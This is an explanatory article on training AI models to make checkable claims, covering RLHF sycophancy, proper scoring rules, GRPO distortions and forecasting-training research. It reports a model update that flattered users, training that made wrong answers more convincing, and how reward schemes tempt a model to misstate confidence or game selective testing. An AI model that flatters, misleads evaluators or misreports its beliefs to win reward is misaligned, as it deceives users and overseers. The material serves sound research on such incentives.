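# Rewarding AIs for claims that can be checked: scored predictions, experiments, debate and prediction markets

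## How a claim can earn a reward

Developers can train an AI to make true statements about the world by rewarding it for statements that prove true and penalising it for those that prove false. They can score the AI's predictions against later events, run an experiment to test them, have two AIs argue over a statement before a judge, or let AIs trade against other forecasters in a market. In all of these schemes, a claim is a statement about the world, with or without a probability attached, for which an AI may earn a reward. Settling a claim means deciding, for the purpose of assigning the reward, whether it was true.

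The rewards act through reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses it to train ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Whether the model becomes more truthful depends on what the ratings measure.

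### When the reward is approval

For chatbots, the ratings come largely from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. The reward model's scores serve as the chatbot's reward. The method's weakness is that raters sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them.

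Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this does damage. Take prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under light training,

change in the rate of endorsement ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

where r is the learned reward, β is the strength of the training, and the covariance runs over the responses the model would have given beforehand. The covariance is positive when endorsing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. It is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user to begin with, since training then has little endorsement to amplify.

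OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. It made this diagnosis after the fact, and no controlled experiment supports it.

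Other evidence suggests that approval training causes only part of models' sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Most of it was present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. The preference stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise found that the responses raters preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A better reward alone would not produce an honest model, because some of the sycophancy comes from earlier training.

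A related worry is that training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the training made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators but did not make answers correct more often. A later check of their code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model's input left out the story that the questions were about, and the model in training usually received too little of it to work out the answer. The critics reran one setting with those faults repaired and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the original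 figures are weak evidence of how strong that incentive is.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The loss is small, and the falsehoods look like a by-product, because one model became no more persuasive when told to make things up. A reward for persuasion can do harm without favouring lies, simply because it does not reward accuracy.

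Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to measurement, since it is easier to tell whether an AI persuaded someone than whether it persuaded them of something true. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for "grounded rewards", which come from the environment, such as exam results for a tutoring system or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. Their main reason is capability. A rater who judges an idea before anyone has tried it will mark down good ideas he doesn't appreciate, so the AI cannot learn to surpass him. The same argument applies to truth, because a rater who holds a false belief will mark down the correct answer.

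### What can settle a claim

Suppose that a model proposes a filter for another model's training data and claims that the filter will cut that model's error rate by at least two percentage points. The proposing model would put the probability of this at 70% if it had nothing to gain by giving a different number. Testing the claim would cost $10,000, and would involve training the other model with and without the filter and comparing the error rates. Claims of this kind are routine in AI research.

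An outcome or measurement can settle the claim if someone pays for the test. A person or a weaker model can also act as judge, hearing the arguments and deciding whether the claim is true. Or the reward can depend on other forecasters' reports instead of the result, so that the model earns more when its probability fits theirs. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) applied this approach to peer review, where no later event reveals what score a paper deserved.

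The schemes for rewarding claims differ mainly in whether they use measurements, verdicts or other forecasters' reports. A measurement ties the reward most closely to the world, but it takes money or time. A verdict takes less of both, but an AI may win it by being persuasive rather than right. Debate is meant to limit this by giving each AI an opponent. Other forecasters' reports are also easy to get, but the forecasters can all be wrong together. Some schemes combine these methods. In a prediction market, the price reflects what other traders think, while the final payout usually depends on the outcome.

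### Scoring rules

Once a claim has been settled, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the result into a reward. The obvious scoring rules are flawed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she said 70% for sun and the sun shines, she gets 0.7. In the data filter example, a model that believes the claim is 70% likely and states a probability of q has an expected score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This score is highest when q is 100%, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

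A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real belief gives the highest expected reward. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses S(p, q) for the expected score from reporting p when one believes q, so a rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. The strict version is the useful one, because a rule that always gives a score of zero is also proper.

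The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Lower is better, so the score works as a loss, and a trainer rewards the model with its negative. To see why the rule is proper, let p be the real belief. The model expects the claim to prove true with probability p, for a loss of (1 − q)², and false with probability 1 − p, for a loss of q². Its expected loss is

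p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects the model's uncertainty about the filter and does not depend on what the model reports. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

The other standard rule is the log score, which is log q if the claim was true and log(1 − q) if it was false, with higher scores being better. The expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that language models are already trained under this rule, since the usual loss for predicting the next word is the log score with its sign reversed.

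For a model that believes 70%, the three rules give these expected values:

| Stated probability | Probability given to what happened (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The Brier score penalises small exaggerations lightly. If a forecaster believes 70% but reports 75%, the expected loss rises by only 0.0025, and reporting 90% raises it by 0.04. The log score penalises confident mistakes severely, and a forecaster who states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) lists this as a drawback of using the log score to train people. In machine learning too, one confident mistake could outweigh thousands of good forecasts, so some developers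 cap the penalty.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

Most reinforcement learning on checkable questions uses a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) explains that expected reward is then highest when the model puts all its probability on a single option. If a model believes there is a 70% chance that a filter will work, and answers "it will work" 70% of the time and "it will not" 30% of the time, it would expect to be right 58% of the time. If it always answers "it will work", it would expect to be right 70% of the time. The reward does not depend on any confidence the model states alongside its answer, so stating an unwarranted 100% does not lower the reward.

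People have the same incentive to overstate their confidence when they are paid this way. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators of computer programs $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2 regardless. An evaluator who was 70% sure could expect $6.60 by claiming full confidence and $3.40 by choosing 75%, the option closest to their actual confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned readers not to treat the stated confidences as true probabilities.

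*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy in which a model gives an answer and a confidence, and receives 1 or 0 for the answer minus the Brier score of the confidence. The model gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, even though this earns a perfect Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. This would not hold if the log score replaced the Brier score. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

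They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that many questions had no sure answer. They measured calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out true. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026, *Narrow Decision Models*). The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the Brier term added, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% against 62.1%). The improvement in calibration carried over to six sets of unfamiliar questions, where the gap was 0.46 with the first reward and 0.21 with the second, though 0.21 is still large.

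Good forecasting requires both calibration and the ability to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. If 60% of proposed data filters work, a model that assigns each one a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Its average Brier score is 0.24. A model that sorts the same filters into one half with a 90% chance of working and another half with a 30% chance is equally well calibrated, but has a better average score of 0.15. Proper scoring rules reward both qualities, which is why forecasters prefer them to a measure of calibration alone.

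### What properness assumes

The proof that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy rests on conditions that an AI developer cannot take for granted. The forecaster must aim only to maximise its expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that scoring rules implicitly treat the forecaster as maximising expected utility, with the score as the utility. If the model also gains when engineers adopt its filter, and that gain is worth more than 0.04 on the Brier scale, it does better by saying 90%. A designer can increase the penalty for exaggeration by multiplying the score by a large enough constant, which keeps the rule proper, but choosing the constant requires knowing roughly how large the competing gain is. It is also unclear what "belief" means for a language model, and Oesterheld and colleagues simply assume that the model has explicit beliefs for its reports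 to match. A proper scoring rule does not guarantee that training will find the reports that would score best, or that the model's beliefs are accurate.

The forecaster must also have no influence over the outcome or its measurement. A model that helps run the filter test could choose the error measure that makes its forecast look most accurate, and publishing a prediction can change what people do. When the forecaster has such influence, the honest report generally no longer has the best expected score.

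Finally, the forecaster must expect the claim to be settled no matter what forecast it gives. Suppose the engineers spend the $10,000 testing only filters that the model gives at least an 80% chance of success, and reward a tested claim with 1 minus its Brier score and an untested one with nothing. If the model believes a filter's chance is 70%, it earns nothing by reporting 70%, but its expected reward for reporting 80% is 0.78. Some claims also take too long to settle for the results to be used in training. Forethought expects that developers will have no true outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, and will have to rely on human feedback instead.

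## Training models on events whose outcomes arrive later

Elections, court rulings and interest-rate decisions settle many claims without anyone running a test. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on such events. They turn each claim into a question, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and score the model's forecasts.

### The training loop

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model wrote several answers per question, each with its own reasoning and probability. The researchers scored each probability against the outcome and used the scores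 to update the model.

Developers can wait for outcomes, but most use events that have already happened. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, so events from the following months can stand in for the future. Using these events provides thousands of settled claims at once, but their outcomes may leak into the text the model is given.

### Comparing forecasts within a group

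Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the engineers will test the data filter whatever the model predicts, and the model produces four forecasts: 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier score. If the filter works, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.1275. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the forecast's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

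| Forecast | Advantage if the filter works | Advantage if it fails | Average, if 70% of such filters work | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 70% | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

When the filter works, the 90% forecast gains most, even if 70% was the best estimate. Failures are rarer, but the 90% forecast loses far more when they happen. Over many such filters, the 70% forecast therefore has the highest average advantage, as it should under a proper scoring rule.

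Standard GRPO then undoes this by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the updates more even in size. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.088 when the filter works and 0.210 when it fails. The division therefore reduces the large penalties from failures relative to the small gains from successes, and the 90% forecast comes out ahead.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out the general result. If outcome k has probability q(k) on the evidence the model has seen, and the rewards have standard deviation σ(k) when k occurs, then in large groups training pushes the model towards

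q̃(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] ÷ Σⱼ [q(j)/σ(j)]

This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The expression equals q(k) only if the spread is the same for every outcome. In the filter example, the target moves from 70% to about 85%. With other spreads, the distortion could make forecasts too cautious instead. Subtracting the mean doesn't cause this distortion.

When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these counts alone don't prove overconfidence. But in a controlled comparison by Ye and colleagues, the division worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever of the two served as the reward. It barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so most of the damage was to calibration.

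Dropping the division made Turtel and colleagues' model start producing gibberish and switching between English and Chinese. They added penalties for gibberish, unwanted languages and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They also showed the model each question only once, because it would start to memorise outcomes on a second pass.

### What training has achieved

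Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, while OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market's own prices scored 0.151. The best version used ReMax, a relative of GRPO that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's mean. It also trained on 100,000 extra machine-written questions and pooled seven forecasts per question. A version without the extra questions or the pooling scored 0.199, so it is unclear how much of the lead over o1 came from training.

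*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a second project from the same company, used the log score as the reward and sampled four forecasts per question. Training on 5,120 questions improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Before training, the model was barely better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. A Qwen3 model seven times its size scored 0.211. The comparison left out the leading commercial models, so it shows that training helps but not how close the trained model comes to the best forecasters.

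In both projects, the developers chose what the model would read. Two later projects trained models to search for evidence themselves. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave a model web search, a page reader and financial data, and trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions with eight attempts at each. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 (lower is better), while Claude Opus 4.5, by then an older model, scored 0.256. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded any to which the market gave less than 10% or more than 90%, but the market still scored 0.189.

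| Project | Test questions | Trained model's Brier score | Best comparison model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | not given |
| Afifi and colleagues | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

The other search project, AlphaBet, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. Its Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible answers, and many of its questions have more than two, so its scores run higher and can't be compared with those above. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. To see whether training had improved the search or the forecasting, Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles each version had found. The trained version's articles improved those models' scores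 by 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions used the same articles, the trained one beat the original by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. In *Do Your Own Research*, too, the clearest changes were better calibration and more frequent forecasts. The untrained model submitted a forecast 79% of the time, and the trained one nearly always did.

Only one project, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained on events that had not yet happened. Every evening, its system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 about the next day. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model. Three small open models trained this way for eight days, and their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.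 On a separate benchmark of at most 50 questions a day over five days, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search, but that is too few questions to rank models with similar scores.

### How much the margins mean

Forecasting tests need large samples because each question yields only one yes or no. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score. A gap of that size needs about 320 independent questions to reach statistical significance.

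The lead of Turtel and colleagues' model over o1 was also about 0.01, and it was statistically significant on 1,265 questions. A GRPO-trained version scored nearly the same, but its lead was not significant. If forecasts in *Do Your Own Research* vary as much as Turtel and colleagues' did, a difference measured on 265 questions has a margin of error of roughly 0.02. The paper's 0.002 lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is a tenth of that, and confirming it would take tens of thousands of questions. Its leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models, at 0.019 to 0.032, are better supported.

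The results support the claim that training can make a small model forecast as well as much larger ones on this kind of question, at a lower cost. Afifi and colleagues put the price of a forecast at about 1 cent for their model and 24 cents for Opus 4.5.

### Why a model answers "Unknown"

Unlike yes-or-no questions, many important forecasting questions, such as who will become a country's next prime minister, don't supply the possible answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenForesight, a training set of about 52,000 such questions. For each question, the model gives its best answer and its confidence q that the answer is right.

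They first tried the reward used by Damani and colleagues, which is 1 or 0 for the answer minus the Brier score of the confidence. About 40% of the time, the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is p² when the model states its confidence honestly. Guessing honestly is therefore still better than answering "Unknown", but a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, compared with 0 for "Unknown", so the model gains little by learning to guess. If it states a confidence above 10% for that guess, its expected reward is negative.

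Chandak and colleagues' remedy was to add another point for a right answer. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no loss in Brier score. The expected reward becomes

p + 2pq − q² = p + p² − (q − p)²

The extra p does not depend on the stated confidence, so the expected reward is still highest only at q = p, and the combined reward remains strictly proper for the confidence in a given answer. It also still favours the most likely answer, because p + p² rises with p. The 5% guess now earns 0.0525 on average if the model states 5%, and its expected reward stays positive for stated confidences up to about 28%. But the reward depends only on the model's first answer, so it can't teach a model to divide its probability among several candidates.

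With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 held-out questions, but did worse than it on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training method may not transfer well. When Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They suspect that training on articles chosen in advance left the model poor at searching, since it searched and read less than the original model.

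### Leaked answers

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The answer can be in the text the model reads or in its original training data.

A question may give away its own answer. More than 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight contained the answer, even though the model that wrote them was told to leave it out. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the answer's exact words removed the rest. Training a model on the uncleaned questions made it worse at forecasting, and Chandak and colleagues think it may have learned to look for hints.

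Search engines are another source of leaks. News sites update old articles, and search rankings reflect what later turned out to be important. OpenForesight avoided this by using fixed monthly snapshots of the news and stopping a month before each question's settlement date. *Do Your Own Research* allowed live searches, but blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date and had another model check each result.

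Choosing only settled questions can also reveal their answers. If a question asks whether a minister will resign before December and it settled in June, she resigned. Turtel and colleagues limited their test set to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, so that settling early did not affect whether a question was included.

The second kind of leak is harder to rule out, because developers don't always disclose when a model's training data ends. *Future-as-Label* tested Qwen3 on forecasts dated from February 2025 onwards, and describes its training events as falling after the model's cutoff. Chandak and colleagues found no official cutoff for Qwen3 and tested only on events from May 2025, after its release. Some of the *Future-as-Label* test events may therefore have been in the model's original training data. The model scored near chance before it was trained to forecast, which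 suggests that it remembered little of them.

Live questions avoid both kinds of leak, since nobody knows the answer yet. But a model answering them can still copy other forecasters, and FutureWorld did not stop its models from looking at prediction markets. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened the commercial models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured.

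### What a single outcome can teach

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) uses a die to show how a single outcome can reward a bad forecast. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six. When a six does come up, though, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward, and training makes the reasoning behind it more likely, however bad it was. These errors cancel out over enough questions, but real events are scarce and varied. A country may hold a presidential election only once every four years, and each one differs from the last.

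To see how much this slows learning, Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. He replaced each answer in the training data with 100 or 0, drawing 100 with that probability. He trained two models this way, using different random draws. One ended up closer to a model trained on the exact answers, and the other closer to a model that had learned only the answer format. Two runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but they show that luck in the outcomes can decide whether a small training run succeeds.

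Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse, because bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by chance. Chandak and colleagues used open-ended questions partly for this reason. Training on them did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions, so the team added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set.

A model can also be trained to predict the market price instead of the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that the price is a better target when there are few similar events to learn from, and the outcome is better when there are many. Levy trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and its predictions were closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But the test measured agreement with the market rather than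 accuracy, and this kind of training doesn't reward a model for being right when the market is wrong.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. They cite earlier work that counted a forecast as correct if it was on the outcome's side of the market price and within 15 percentage points of it. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count.

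### When outcomes are slow

FutureWorld's questions settle within a day, and those in *Do Your Own Research* within 90 days of the forecast. Replaying past events does not help much with longer forecasts, because only events after the end of the model's original data are safe to use, and that period is usually months long. The period may also be unrepresentative: Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained on economic forecasts from a boom may do badly in a downturn.

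To learn more from each outcome, AlphaBet has the model forecast each event on several dates beforehand and scores every forecast. Compared with using one date per event, this improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made within three days. It also gave the model almost four times as many training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

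Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding an early forecast for matching a later market price, without waiting for the outcome. A model could be rewarded in February for a forecast it made in December about an event due in March. The later price reflects more information, but it is still only traders' opinion of what will happen.

Researchers can also check whether long-range forecasts are consistent, such as whether the probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues report that, on questions running to 2028, one overall measure of inconsistency fell 15% after training, but results on the check of opposites got 46% worse. Consistency is also a weak substitute for an outcome, because a model's forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

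### Writing and settling questions automatically

People can't write and check questions fast enough for large training runs, so language models increasingly do both. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), models with web access drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other models checked whether each question was high-quality, unambiguous and possible for a model to resolve, and 1,499 passed. Months later, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved any disagreements.

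An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand. Based on this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to settle, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the system settled about 5% wrongly. Because the sample was small, the share settled wrongly could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The Gemini agents never declared a question void, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed their sources.

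Wrongly settled outcomes change which forecasts score best. If 5% of outcomes are reversed at random, a model with an estimate of 99% scores best on average by forecasting 94%, and one with an estimate of 70% by forecasting 68%, so the reward mildly favours caution. Systematic errors would be worse, because the forecaster could score higher by predicting the errors. For example, if the model that settles questions relies on early news reports that later prove false, the forecaster scores higher by predicting the reports than by predicting the event.

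The need to settle questions also limits which ones get asked. Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if the checker was very certain that a model could settle it. OpenForesight left out questions with numerical answers, and kept a test question only if a model with web search could find the answer. Over five days, FutureWorld discarded 35.65% of its questions because their answers were not available on time. The trained models have therefore mostly practised on short-range, well-reported events, and their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on obscure or disputed claims. A claim about a data filter, for example, would appear in these sets only if someone had tested it and published the result.

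### How the best models compare with people

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's, but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

The running benchmark ForecastBench gave the same ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, scored 0.081. The median forecast from the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Lee and colleagues report that in summer 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 and superforecasters scored 0.096. The gap narrowed from 0.026 to 0.020, although the benchmark's questions change over time.

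Professional forecasters also led the AI systems in Metaculus's comparisons, but Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that a system from the forecasting company Mantic beat the combined forecast of the broader Metaculus community in the Metaculus Cup in autumn 2025. Mantic also trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on event outcomes, which raised its score on a Metaculus scale from 38.6 to 45.8, about the same as the scores of the best general-purpose models.

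The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that AI would catch up with the experts in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate of one to two. The 2025 standings predate many of the models in use by autumn 2026, and newer models have tended to forecast better. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, where lower scores are better, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134. The gap between AI and the experts has probably narrowed since October 2025, but those results cannot show whether it has closed.

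## Predictions settled by experiments run for the purpose

News reports settle only the claims they cover. To reward an AI for a claim about a data filter, for example, a developer usually has to pay for an experiment. Before anyone runs the experiment, the AI predicts the result and states how likely it is. Someone else then runs the experiment, and the result determines the AI's reward.

The developer can reward the model for its forecast, for example with the Brier score of its 70% estimate that a filter will work, or for the result, with a reward that grows the further the error rate falls. Rewarding the result encourages good proposals but gives the model no reason to state an honest probability. Rewarding the forecast gives it that reason, but the model can then earn the reward by correctly predicting that its own filters will fail.

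### Rewarding ideas that people could not have had

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how people could train an AI to produce safety research that they can barely understand. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that people can confirm far more than they can come up with. He argued for rewarding the proposals that worked, since people can see the results of an AI's experiments afterwards.

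In his example, an AI controls the keyboard of a computer with no network connection. It must break the computer's security and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the attack worked, even if nobody understands how. Researchers could test lie detectors for AI systems in the same way, by training an AI to say that the sky is green and checking whether the detector eventually stops catching the lie.

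The argument is strongest when anyone can read the result. If a person has to interpret it, the reward again depends partly on approval, which has the same weaknesses here as it does for chatbots. There is also little evidence yet that models propose ideas beyond people's reach. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models propose AI research experiments for another agent to run. A model labeled 540 of the resulting submissions for novelty and found none with a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' submissions had no such component either. The test does not show what models would propose after training on results.

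No paper is the standard statement of the scheme, but *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) comes close. It proposes that a model keep a ledger of claims and be rewarded according to how they turn out. The plan starts with past data and moves on to fields where tests are quick and automatic, such as software performance and automated biology labs. Its hypothesis fails if models trained this way forecast no better than models trained on a judge's ratings. The paper also argues that such a system would have a reason not to deceive its overseers, because deception would lower its score, but this holds only for deceptions that a test would expose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated research would produce.

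### Testing one claim in ten

Suppose the model makes 100 claims about filters, and each test costs $10,000. Testing them all would cost $1 million. The engineers could instead wait until the model has committed to its forecasts, give each claim a one-in-ten chance of being tested, and multiply the scores of the tested claims by ten. Testing would then cost $100,000 on average.

The model's incentives stay the same. Let s be the score a forecast would earn if tested, and let π be the chance of a test. The model receives s/π for a tested claim and nothing for an untested one, so

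expected reward = π × (s/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = s

This holds for every forecast the model could make, so the honest forecast is still the best one. But the reward becomes much noisier. Its variance is

E[s²]/π − (E[s])²

where E stands for the expected value. A model that honestly states 70% has a score of −0.09 if the filter works and −0.49 if it fails. Its variance is 0.034 when the engineers test every claim and 0.733 when they test one in ten.

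Much of this extra noise comes from the jump between a reward of zero for an untested claim and a large penalty for a tested one. The engineers can reduce the noise by giving every untested claim a typical score b and every tested claim b + (s − b)/π, which keeps the expected reward at s.

| | Test every claim | Test one in ten | Test one in ten, with b = −0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
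| Variance of the reward | 0.034 | 0.733 | 0.336 |
| Average cost for 100 claims | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Even the improved version has ten times the variance of full testing. The engineers would therefore need 1,000 claims, about 100 of them tested, to measure the model's average score as precisely as they could by testing every claim in a set of 100. Random auditing gives the model a reason to be honest about all 1,000 claims, including the 900 or so that nobody tests, but it does not make each test more informative.

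Auditing also removes the incentive to misreport that arises when engineers test only the filters with high forecasts. If they test only filters with a forecast of at least 80%, a model whose honest forecast is 90% does better by reporting 79%, because an untested claim scores 0 and the honest forecast has an expected score of −0.09. If tested claims earned a positive reward, a less confident model would exaggerate to get a test. If the engineers instead test a random half of the filters at or above 80% and a random one in twenty of the rest, and multiply the scores by 2 and by 20 respectively, the expected reward for any forecast is the same as if every filter were tested. This works only if every forecast has some chance of being tested.

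Some common training practices would undo the correction. Suppose the engineers test one claim in ten and cap the penalty for any claim at 5 to keep training stable. A model that believes 70% then has a lower expected loss if it claims certainty (0.15) than if it reports 70% (0.21), because the cap halves the penalty for being certain and wrong. Standard GRPO can also undo the correction, because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the multiplier. This does little harm when every claim is equally likely to be tested, but it matters when the chance of a test depends on the forecast.

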